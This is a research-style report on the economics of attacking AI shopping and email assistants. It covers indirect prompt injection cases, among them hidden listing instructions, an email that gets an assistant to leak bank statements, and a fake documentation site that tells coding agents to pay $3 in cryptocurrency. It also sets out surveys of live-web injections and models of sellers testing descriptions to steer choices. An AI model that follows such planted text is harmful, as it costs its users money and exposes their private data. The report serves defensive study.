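# Attack incentives against AI assistants that buy and choose information for their users

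## What these assistants do and how outsiders can influence them

These AI assistants are programs that search, compare, buy, book, read mail or select information for a user. Each is built around a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to respond to text with more text, which can be an answer, a search query or a command such as a click on a button. Ordinary software around the model carries out the commands and feeds the results back to it. Companies mostly call such programs agents. The company that builds or runs an agent is its provider.

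Nearly everything an assistant reads while it works comes from people other than its user. Shops write product pages, customers write reviews and strangers send email. Some of these people stand to gain if the assistant picks their product, sends them money, shares a private file or repeats their version of events. In this report, an "attacker" is any outsider who shapes what the assistant reads in order to gain at the user's expense, which includes both fraudsters and sellers who act legally.

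### One purchase, from request to memory

In November 2026, OpenAI demonstrated how its personal agents, which it calls dots, can handle a request such as finding a spring coat under $100. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card*, the agent searches, finds something suitable and reports back, and a payment screen appears once the user decides to buy. The main security question is who writes the text the agent reads during this process.

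The user writes a request, and the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt) come before it. The assistant may also add its own notes from earlier sessions, for example that the user wears a medium and dislikes zips.

Outsiders can first influence the assistant when it searches. The assistant turns the request into a query and gets back titles, prices and short descriptions. Sellers write these, a search engine or marketplace chooses their order, and some may be advertisements. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform*, retailers have also been able to feed their catalogues and promotions directly into ChatGPT since March 2026, and OpenAI connects Shopify merchants automatically.

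Then the assistant opens the pages of a few coats. On each page, the seller wrote the description and fabric details, past customers (or people posing as them) wrote the reviews and gave the star ratings, and the marketplace wrote the delivery terms. *OpenAI launches shopping assistant* (Jones, 2025) reported that OpenAI's shopping research tool searches public websites and reads online reviews before it recommends anything, and avoids "low quality" sites. Reviews are probably the easiest part for an outsider to influence, since a person doesn't need a shop to post one.

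The assistant writes the comparison itself, but it uses other people's material. If a seller describes a polyester coat as wool, the assistant puts "wool" in the comparison table, makes its choice from that table, and reports the choice to the user.

At checkout the seller again supplies text, including the total, the delivery options and perhaps an offer of insurance. In OpenAI's payment system, the user then reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the purchase is charged to the real card. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number. The dot automatically gives the shop the shipping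 address and contact details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

This approval works fairly well for catching a wrong amount or an extra item. The user is much less likely to catch a poor choice of coat, because the approval request shows only a list of items and a total, not the coats the assistant passed over or the reviews that decided its choice.

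Finally, the assistant may record in its memory that the user bought this brand and liked it. It writes these notes itself, but they can include something it read on a page, and a false claim saved this way could influence later purchases.

### The parties

The user pays for the coat and wears it. The assistant's provider earns income from subscriptions and perhaps from fees or advertising. The seller wants the sale. A reviewer may be an honest customer, a friend of the seller or a rival. An advertiser pays for prominence. The platform, meaning a marketplace that hosts many sellers, ranks the results and decides whose text stays up. The bank and the card network process the payment and can refuse it. A criminal can pose as almost any of the others, for example as a shop that does not exist, a satisfied customer or a sender of invoices. One company may hold several of these roles. Amazon,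 for example, is a platform, a seller and the provider of its own assistants.

A single attack can harm the user, sellers and the platform at once, though the user may suffer little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built a set of tests around this point, ran it in an existing mock online shop and sorted attacks by whether the victim was the user, a seller or the platform. In one example, a planted review pushes the assistant towards a particular product. The user may still get an acceptable purchase, but competing sellers lose out and the platform's rankings become less trustworthy. Other attacks harm a seller directly, through malicious cancellations or inflated orders.

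### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from a page

Wang and colleagues also give a compact description of the loop. Call the user's task *x*. At step *t* the assistant observes something, *o*ₜ, such as a web page, and takes an action, *a*ₜ, such as a click. It chooses the action from the whole history so far:

*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ}, and *a*ₜ = A(*h*ₜ), where A stands for the assistant.

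In the coat example, *x* is one short line from the user. The first observation is a page of search results, the first action is a click, and the second observation is a product page with forty reviews. After ten steps, the model's input contains the user's line and thousands of words written by strangers, and the model computes its next action from all of it. Wang and colleagues write that the assistant has "no reliable mechanism" for treating the user's line as an instruction and the rest as data.

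A language model can act on instructions in text it was only supposed to read, because it has learned from examples to follow instructions in text and has no separate field for data. Conventional software rarely has this problem with a form, since a properly written program stores whatever a customer types into the "surname" box as a surname. Providers can label outside text and train the model to discount commands inside it; OpenAI calls its research on this the Instruction Hierarchy. This training makes the model less likely to obey a stranger. But the labels are part of the same input, the discounting is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep trying new wording. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls prompt injection a "hard, open problem".

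In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content the assistant reads, such as a review or an email, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attack is called indirect because it leaves the user's own input unchanged, whereas direct prompt injection alters it.

OpenAI gives two examples. In the first, a landlord hides text in an apartment listing so that the assistant recommends it regardless of the user's stated preferences. In the second, a stranger emails someone whose assistant is going through overnight email, and the assistant finds that person's bank statements and sends them to the stranger. The second attack harms the user more, and it requires only an inbox that accepts mail, not a visit to a suspicious website.

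The attacker needs no special access. Wang and colleagues let their attacker write only reviews, their ratings and seller-provided product details, and ruled out tampering with the assistant or the platform. The injected text still achieved the attacker's aim in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the assistant.

### Persuasion, the provider's own bias, and plain error

A seller can get its coat chosen without giving the assistant any orders. The product page can describe an ordinary coat as the warmest in its class, and twenty of the seller's friends can repeat the claim in reviews. This is persuasion, which makes an option look better but leaves the choice to the reader. An assistant that gives weight to such claims is weighing the evidence, as its user asked, but the evidence is slanted. The result may be the same as with an injection. Security engineers call either one steering when it changes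 which product, seller or source the assistant picks while the assistant still appears to do its task.

The difference between commands and persuasion matters for defence because a filter that scans pages for commands will miss a false statement about wool. It also matters for the law, since much persuasion is ordinary advertising. The line between the two is not sharp, even in OpenAI's own usage. In its bank-statement example, the email contains "misinformation" that tricks the model, which need not be a command.

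An assistant's provider can tilt its choices without any outsider. When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it described the product results as "organic and unsponsored" and ranked purely on relevance. CBS News' *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with new "Checkout" tool* reported that merchants also paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale. The fee doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's description, but it gives a provider a reason to prefer the shops that pay it, and users cannot check the ranking. Discussing the catalogue feeds, The Decoder similarly said it was unclear whether ChatGPT would systematically favour connected retailers over others. OpenAI so far takes no cut on ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature it introduced in November 2026, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

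Meta has a different interest because it depends on advertising. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, Meta's advertising systems do not receive users' conversations with its agent, Muse, but the company said that activities such as shopping could "indirectly" influence the ads people see. All of this is evidence of motive, but none of it shows that either company has skewed a recommendation.

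Assistants also sometimes make mistakes. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* recounts how a San Francisco founder told an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. According to OpenAI's own November 2025 figures, reported by Jones, its shopping research tool found items meeting every part of a request 64% of the time, compared with 37% for ChatGPT's earlier product answers. Errors this frequent make attacks harder to notice, because a user who receives a coat that doesn't match the request will reasonably assume that the assistant made a mistake.

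### Shop-owned assistants and assistants that buy across shops

The Paypers, summarising a report by Riskified, a company that sells fraud prevention to merchants, describes two kinds of shopping assistant. Some belong to a shop, such as Amazon's Rufus, Walmart's Sparky and Ask Macy's. Others, such as Muse and dots, work across shops on the user's behalf.

A shop-owned assistant works mainly from one catalogue and one set of reviews. The owner can remove an outsider's dishonest listing or ban the seller. The owner also profits from the sale, so the user should expect less help finding a cheaper product elsewhere. An assistant that shops across the open web can find that product, but it reads pages that no single party polices. Amazon's "Buy for Me" falls between the two, because the customer confirms the order on an Amazon checkout page and Amazon then buys the product from another brand's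 website.

Sellers partly determine where an assistant can shop. The Indian Express reports that Amazon blocked Muse shortly after its release, citing privacy and security, while steering customers towards its own Alexa. Delta and United Airlines also ban purchases by outside agents, according to Engadget.

### What was on offer in late 2026

OpenAI's first payment feature, Instant Checkout, let users buy from certain merchants inside a chat. By March 2026 the company had dropped it because it "did not offer the level of flexibility" OpenAI wanted, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026). OpenAI kept product search and returned checkout to the retailers. Assistants that pay returned in the autumn. Meta launched Muse on 8 September (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026), OpenAI announced dots on 29 September, and ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November.

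| Assistant | Can it pay? | What the user approves | What it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Yes, where shops admit it | Every purchase | The web and retailer apps; email and calendar if the user connects them |
| dots (OpenAI) | Yes, through ChatGPT Wallet; at launch only for US subscribers to the Pro plan | Every purchase, with a security check | The web; any of more than 4,000 apps the user connects |
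| ChatGPT product search (OpenAI) | No, the retailer handles checkout | The user completes the purchase | Retailers' catalogues, public websites, reviews |
| Rufus (Amazon) | Yes, on Amazon | Reports differ | Amazon's shop |
| Sparky (Walmart) | It helps with ordering | The final purchase | Walmart's products and reviews |

The two companies that sell cross-shop agents are explicit about approval. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says purchases "need your approval every time", and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. The evidence on the shops' own assistants is second-hand, and reports about Rufus conflict. The Paypers says the customer approves the final purchase, but CBS News reports that Rufus can watch a price and complete the purchase when the price reaches a level the customer has set. Both may be right if setting the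 price counts as approval. Either way, a standing order like this comes closest to a purchase that nobody looks at when it happens.

These assistants face far fewer restrictions on reading than on paying. A Muse user can let it read email without letting it send any, and Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links, which a thief would look for first. But once connected, Muse checks the inbox for anything important on its own, so a stranger's message can reach it without any request from the user. Between tasks, a dot also does "proactive research" in connected apps, though The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* notes that in this mode it cannot send messages, change app content or control a browser. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December, gives the everyday example of a dot noticing that a television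 the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. The dot must already know about the purchase to do this.

People also use these assistants more to research products than to buy them. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to research products, and Muse has over 10 million users. But The Indian Express reports that DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents. For now, far more people are exposed to slanted recommendations than to diverted payments.

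Providers and card networks expect assistants to ask for approval less often. Visa told the Associated Press that agents would at first still ask the consumer before most purchases (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The safeguards would rely on biometric checks and records of what the user authorised. Other payment schemes are developing such records into digitally signed payment mandates. A user who had pre-approved "clothing, up to $100" would first see the spring coat when it arrived.

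## Estimating what an assistant is worth to an attacker

A seller who rewrites a coat listing to win over assistants and a thief who hides a payment instruction in one face the same sum:

expected profit = *N* × *p* × *g* − *C* − *F*

*N* is the number of exposed sessions, in which an assistant reads the attacker's text. The attack success rate, *p*, is the share of these sessions in which the attacker achieves their aim, and *g* is the gain from each success. *C* is the cost of preparing the text and getting it in front of assistants. *F* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would then lose, such as a seller account, the proceeds or their freedom.

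The formula extends one from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which they apply to hackers who work for money. They multiply the profit from each victim by the number of victims, then subtract the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. They leave out any penalty, which is reasonable for criminals the police can't reach. But many of those with a reason to attack shopping assistants are sellers, who could lose their shop, bank account and reputation.

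### Money, private data and influence

If the attacker wants the assistant to pay them, *g* is the sum the assistant sends, minus whatever the bank recovers. A spending cap limits *g*. *N* is fairly small for now, since it counts only sessions with an assistant that can pay, and *p* falls whenever the user has to approve the amount. The expected penalty is high, because the loss appears on the victim's statement and the payment usually goes to an account in somebody's name. The attacker can lower that risk by asking for cryptocurrency, or by taking so little each time that nobody checks.

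Private data is harder to price because only a little of it is worth much to a stranger. Carlini and colleagues tried to quantify this using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Conventional software scanned the collection for $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, though nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found more than 600, with over 95% of its finds correct. They calculated that the language model becomes the better buy once a password is worth more than $0.40 to the thief, or a credit card number more than $4.48. These figures are break-even points, not market prices, and people emailed each other passwords more freely in Enron's day than they do now.

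The researchers then gave a stronger model each employee's mail and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer might earn far more from such a secret than from a card number, but running the whole collection through a model capable of finding it would cost several thousand dollars at 2025 prices.

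Carlini and colleagues considered a criminal who has already broken into the victim's computer and pays for a model to search it. A mailbox assistant can already search the user's mail, so an attacker who can give it instructions through an email or a calendar invitation doesn't need to break in. The user's subscription also pays for the search. Stealing information probably carries a lower expected penalty than stealing money, too, because the theft doesn't appear on a bank statement.

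An attacker who tries to influence a choice gains only when the assistant picks something it would not have picked anyway. So *p* is the share of sessions that go the attacker's way with the altered text, minus the share that do without it. For a seller, *g* is the profit on one extra sale. For a propagandist, the value of one changed opinion is hard to estimate, though a campaign can at least compare its cost per reader with the price of an advertisement. *N* is much larger than for payments, because people use assistants mainly for research. *F* is often close to zero, because flattering descriptions are usually legal. Descriptions of shops that do not exist are an exception, and chatbots have recommended such shops too.

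### Why assistants raise the sum

Altering a listing takes the same effort whether ten assistants read it or ten thousand. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research calls such attacks scalable and contrasts them with targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Because scalable attacks reach far more people, a targeted attacker has to choose victims who are worth more than average and needs a way to identify them.

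Users of the same assistant share one model, so text that fools it in one session will probably fool it in many others. Scam emails have also been scalable for decades, but their readers vary, and a message that fools one person may not fool another. Correlated failures make testing much more valuable to an attacker, though they do not by themselves raise the average success rate. Suppose an attacker has ten versions of a text, each with a one-in-ten chance of working on a particular model. A version that works succeeds in 30% of sessions, and the others never succeed. An attacker who picks a version blindly can expect a success rate of 3%. An attacker who first tries all ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works, and can expect a rate of about 20%. If instead every version fooled roughly 3% of a varied human audience, testing would gain the attacker almost nothing.

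An attacker can test cheaply by subscribing to the same assistant as the victims and asking it to shop. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found one widely distributed text on the open web that appeared to be a trial, possibly to learn which AI systems would respond before attempting a more damaging attack.

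The attacker also doesn't need to get past a human reader. A scammer who targets people has to build a convincing shop, and any visitor may report it. Text meant for assistants can sit in parts of a page that a browser never displays. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that about 87% of the injections it collected from live websites were invisible to people. But honest sellers have few reasons to write invisible instructions, so a provider can treat them as a warning sign.

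### A worked example

In this invented example, assistants read a seller's listing in 20,000 sessions a month and choose it in 10% of them. The seller alters the text and the share rises to 30%, increasing monthly sales from 2,000 to 6,000. At a margin of $6, the 4,000 extra sales earn the seller $24,000 a month. Each of those 4,000 buyers pays $4 more than the item the assistant would otherwise have chosen would cost, so together they lose $16,000. The seller gains more than the users lose because part of the money comes from rival sellers, who lose those 4,000 sales.

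If a thief's text reaches the same number of sessions and diverts a $200 payment in 0.5% of them, the thief steals 100 payments, or $20,000 in total.

| | Steered purchases | Stolen payments |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed sessions per month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Success rate | 20 percentage points above the usual share | 0.5% |
| Gain per success | $6 | $200 |
| Revenue per month | $24,000 | $20,000 |
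| Revenue per exposed session | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| Users affected | 4,000 | 100 |
| Loss per affected user | $4 | $200 |

The thief and the seller earn similar amounts in the first month, and would earn exactly the same if the thief's success rate were 0.6% instead of 0.5%. The bigger difference is how long each can continue. A hundred people who are each missing $200 will phone their banks, which will try to reverse the payments and close the account. If the banks recover half the money, the thief is left with $10,000 and needs a new identity. The seller's buyers never saw the cheaper coat, so they don't know they lost $4, and few people would dispute that amount anyway. If nothing changes, the seller will have taken $288,000 by the end of the year.

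The steering figure depends heavily on traffic. At $1.20 per exposed session, $600 of work pays for itself after 500 sessions, which takes less than a day in this example. A listing that assistants read 50 times a month would earn only $60 a month from the same trick and take ten months to cover the cost. A seller with hundreds of low-traffic listings could still profit by applying one tested text to all of them. The lift might not last, because once rivals copy the trick, each seller may end up with roughly its old share of sales, while users are left with listings they can trust less.

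### Attacks that do not pay

Most weaknesses never make anyone rich, but an estimate like this can make almost any of them look lucrative. Florêncio and Herley (2011) observe in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most internet users appear to escape harm each year. This is puzzling if a system is only as strong as its weakest link, as security engineers often assume, because attackers who exploited every weak link should harm most users.

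Their explanation is that someone who attacks the whole population needs to profit on average, and having some easy victims does not guarantee that. They give the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. A thief could rob a few people this way, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that many technically possible attacks are unprofitable on average.

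Laboratory results alone don't show what an assistant is worth to an attacker. A researcher who gets an assistant to leak one bank statement has measured *p* in one setting, but not how many such assistants an attacker could reach, what the statement would sell for, or how soon somebody would notice. The attack also has to do better than break even, because criminals can already defraud people directly with methods they know and have little reason to switch until attacking assistants pays better.

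Carlini and colleagues offer a partial answer by arguing that language models reduce the cost of studying each victim, which is the cost that defeats the dog's-name thief. Until now, criminals have had to choose between attacking many people generically and studying a few closely. A model can study each victim for a few dollars or less, so criminals can tailor attacks to many people. The attacks don't have to be reliable, either. If 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses about 10% of the revenue.

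In one test, the researchers had a model operate a real bank's website as if an attacker had slipped code into the victim's browser. The model set up a $500 transfer with 11 clicks and 7 form entries. The computing cost $3, less than 1% of the potential gain. But the researchers relayed the model's commands by hand, and the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. A check like this can reduce *p* to nearly zero, however little the attempt costs.

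Some of their other results support the sceptics. They paid $270 to have a model examine 200 little-used browser extensions, and it found three serious flaws. Companies with millions of users pay an average reward of $501 for a comparable flaw, so the researchers judged it very unlikely that attacking extensions with fewer than a thousand users would be profitable at that price. They expected this to change as models became cheaper, noting that one small model was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of the price.

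Attacks on assistants favour the attacker more than these experiments do, because the victim's own assistant does the work. The attacker pays to write, test and place the attack, but doesn't pay $3 for every victim. The main remaining obstacle is reaching enough sessions, which is much harder for a thief than for a seller who only wants a recommendation.

### What researchers have found on live websites

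If attacks on assistants paid well, we would expect to see them on real websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages, saved in October 2025 by the public archive Common Crawl, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and found that more than half were harmless, such as those in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

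They added texts found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387, and sorted the texts by apparent purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stopping AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
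| Exposing AI systems that pose as people | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections would earn nobody any money. The most common one is a request for random numbers, and the typical author seems to be a website owner who is annoyed with the companies that copy its pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Fewer than 2% were in comments and similar user posts, so strangers rarely planted instructions on other people's pages. About two-thirds of the pages that the researchers could check already contained an injection a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the injections work, since leaving a line of text on a page takes no effort.

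Promotion is the only profitable aim that is common in the collection, at about 10%. This share includes 1,040 attempts to promote content or products and 502 to force positive reviews. Shopping was also among the topics with raised rates even on some popular websites. Google reported a similar mixture in April 2026, after its own search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to keep AI systems away and businesses promoting themselves, including one elaborate text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and judged them less sophisticated than methods researchers had published the year before.

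Khodayari and colleagues have no category for payments, but security companies that hunt for malicious sites do find attempts to trigger them. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, classed 6.2% of its detections as attempts at unauthorised transactions and 28.6% as attempts only to produce irrelevant output. It gave no total, so these shares can't show how common such attempts are on the web.

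Unit 42's examples also show how hard it is to tell real theft attempts from jokes. One hidden text asks the assistant to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 rates its severity as high, but it could be a joke, since one of the two sites that carry it is named "shifty pumpkin" and a serious thief probably wouldn't expect $5,000 to leave an account unnoticed. In a more clearly commercial example, a page selling "military glasses" with fake comments contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a real ad-checking system.

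The best evidence of people trying to make money from payments came in July 2026, when Zscaler, another security company, described a fake documentation site for programming software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the site's operators used hidden text to tell coding assistants that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The operators also manipulated search results so that assistants would find the site, which is part of the cost *C*. The same site tried to cheat human programmers, so the instructions for assistants were probably added to an existing scam at little extra cost.

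Stealing only three dollars makes sense once the formula includes the expected penalty. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspected the criminals chose amounts of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within assistants' spending limits. Zscaler ran its own assistant on the site with 26 different models, and four of them paid. If visiting assistants used those 26 models equally, and the same four always paid, each exposed session would be worth about 46 cents. A thousand sessions would bring in around $460, though few coding assistants are likely to have access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

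In Zscaler's second case, a fake website for the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained hidden text that presented it as the authoritative site. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake as legitimate, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

Most of the instructions now planted in web pages rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, using four page formats. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models did so in 0.6%. Wang and colleagues' injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs in their mock shop. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from effort. Wang and colleagues wrote text for a particular shop and aim, while most website owners copy a stock phrase, and 54 templates account for 95% of the whole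 collection. Today's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that assistants would resist an attacker with money at stake.

For theft, the counts fit Florêncio and Herley's account fairly well, in that the attacks are possible but few people seem to find them worth the trouble. There are signs of change. Google saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it gave no absolute numbers, so the rise may be from a very low base. It expects more and better attacks, because assistants can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools, although neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks, so their counts deserve more weight than their warnings.

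All these searches also miss many attacks. Common Crawl has no private email and little social media, and a dishonest site can show instructions to assistants while showing the archive a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they searched for known phrases and could not detect instructions inside images. For shopping, the largest gap is persuasive text, which these searches can't find because it contains no commands. Listings altered like the one that earned $24,000 a month in the worked example could be on thousands of real product pages, and these searches would not count them.

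## Why a gap between the assistant's judgement and the user's cost can be exploited

An assistant that usually chooses well can still lose its user money when somebody else writes part of what it reads. In a simple model of this, the assistant has a list of possible actions, such as buying coat A, buying coat B or buying nothing. Each action has a judged value, *J*, which is how good it looks given everything the assistant has read, and the assistant takes the action with the highest *J*. The user cost, *K*, is how much worse off that action leaves the user than the best action on the list. This cost can be money, privacy, time or a false belief, but measuring it in dollars makes the arithmetic easier.

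The attacker writes some of the text. Let *T* be the set of all texts that a particular attacker could get in front of the assistant, and let *a*(*t*) be the action the assistant takes when it reads one of them, *t*, along with everything else. The assistant is exploitable if

*K*(*a*(*t*)) > *K*(*a*(none)) for at least one *t* in *T*,

where *a*(none) is the action it takes when the attacker adds nothing. A single text that works is enough, however many others fail.

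Text can change *J* without changing *K*. If a seller describes a polyester coat as wool, the coat's judged value rises, but the coat is still polyester. How far an attacker can raise the judged value depends on *T*, which is small for someone who can only post reviews and larger for a seller who controls a whole page. The assistant's list of actions also limits the attacker. If the assistant cannot pay anyone, "send $200 to a stranger" is not on the list, so no text can make that action look best.

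An attacker only has to make a bad action look slightly better than the alternatives. If the attacker wants the assistant to choose coat B, a false complaint about coat A works as well as false praise for coat B. Actions that already look nearly right need the least manipulation. This is consistent with tests described later, in which injected instructions succeeded most often when they stayed close to the user's request.

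### Estimating judged value from choices

Researchers can estimate a judged value from a language model's choices, much as economists do with human shoppers, even though the model may not calculate a score for each coat and may choose differently when asked twice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts at random, added labels such as "Sponsored", and recorded what three models bought. Then they fitted a formula that gives each product a score and makes its chance of selection proportional to *e* raised to that score.

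Some of the things that raised a product's score, such as its position in the grid, don't benefit the user. With GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to the score and being in the leftmost column added another 1.122. These estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, the model would pick the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4%, compared with 12.5% for each if it chose at random. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference.

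The models also overlooked price differences that a user would care about. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed a 1% discount in more than 63% of runs. Newer models in the study made fewer of these mistakes, and even the newest are now more than a year old, so current assistants probably do better.

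*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses a similar formula to simulate a market:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

In the simulation, a good position raises a product's score by as much as 1.30, while quality and price together change it by only about 0.15. Between two otherwise equal products, the assistant would choose the one in the better position about 79% of the time. It would choose the best combination of quality and price over the worst only about 54% of the time. These numbers are assumptions based on earlier experiments, so they illustrate how large the gap could be but don't measure it in any real assistant.

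### The best of a hundred descriptions

Suppose an assistant estimates what a coat is worth with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $5. About two-thirds of its estimates are within $5 of the truth. It compares two coats at the same price and values the first correctly. The second, which belongs to our seller, is worth $10 less than the first.

With a single honest description, the seller's coat wins only if the assistant overrates it by more than $10, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Anyone who tested the assistant on honest listings would find that it gets this choice right almost 98% of the time.

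Now the seller writes 100 descriptions, tries them all, and keeps the one the assistant rates highest. If the errors are independent, the seller fails only when none of the 100 descriptions produces an error above $10. The chance of that is 0.9772¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so the worse coat wins about 90% of the time. The assistant is as accurate as before, but the seller has searched for a description that produces a large error, whereas the error from an honest description is random.

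| How much less the seller's coat is worth | One description | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 16% | 82% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| $10 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | almost 100% |
| $15 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| $20 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

The table also shows a limit on how much less the coat can be worth. A seller needs roughly ten times as many descriptions to do nearly as well with a coat worth $15 less as with one worth $10 less, and at $20 even a thousand descriptions rarely work. A more accurate assistant lowers this limit. If the standard deviation fell to $2.50, the best of 100 descriptions would sell the coat worth $10 less only 0.3% of the time. But the seller could switch to a coat worth $5 less and win 90% of the time again, so the added accuracy would halve what the seller can take from each buyer without making the seller win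 less often.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the descriptions' errors are independent. A hundred ways of saying "warm" might all fool the assistant to about the same degree, or all fail to. If half the variance in the error comes from something every description shares, such as the photograph or the brand name, the best of 100 wins about 38% of the time. If nine-tenths of the variance is shared, it wins about 10% of the time. If all the descriptions have the same error, testing gains the seller nothing and the win rate returns to 2.3%.

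It also returns to 2.3% if the seller can't see which description works and has to choose blindly. Most sellers will be somewhere in between, because they can see their own sales, but those also vary with the weather and rivals' prices. If half the variation in what the seller observes is noise, the best-looking description wins about 38% of the time. A seller who subscribes to the assistant can get a much clearer reading by watching it choose. Even then, the knowledge goes out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference for the bottom row had changed to a preference for the top one.

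Honest competitors can respond in the same way. If the better coat's seller also picks the best of 100 descriptions, both coats look about $12.50 better than they are, and the assistant chooses the worse one only about once in a thousand times. The user then gets the right coat, although both sellers have paid for the testing. A third seller who did no testing will lose to both unless their coat is better by about $12.50.

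Evidence on how well real rewriting works is still modest. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite a product's description once, using data on competitors' sales. The product gained significant market share in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model that did the shopping. A single rewrite per product is closer to the first column of the table than to the third.

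The normal distribution probably fits persuasion better than injection. Under this model, an assistant that typically errs by $5 would essentially never overrate anything by $5,000. Yet a planted instruction can get some assistants to pay a stranger, which is a different kind of error from misjudging a coat. Very large errors are most likely much more common than the table assumes, and a thief would look for ways to cause them.

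### Evidence that accuracy and resistance come apart

A system can be excellent on average and still be easy to beat on purpose, as an experiment with the board game Go shows. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes how its researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Go should have been a hard case because resisting an opponent is the whole purpose of a Go program, whereas a shopping assistant has many other purposes.

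Conventional software has a milder version of the same problem. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier points out that modern applications generally contain hundreds of bugs or more, yet work perfectly well most of the time because ordinary use rarely triggers them. Attackers look for bugs they can trigger deliberately. A provider that tests its assistant on typical requests is in effect measuring how it performs in ordinary use rather than under attack.

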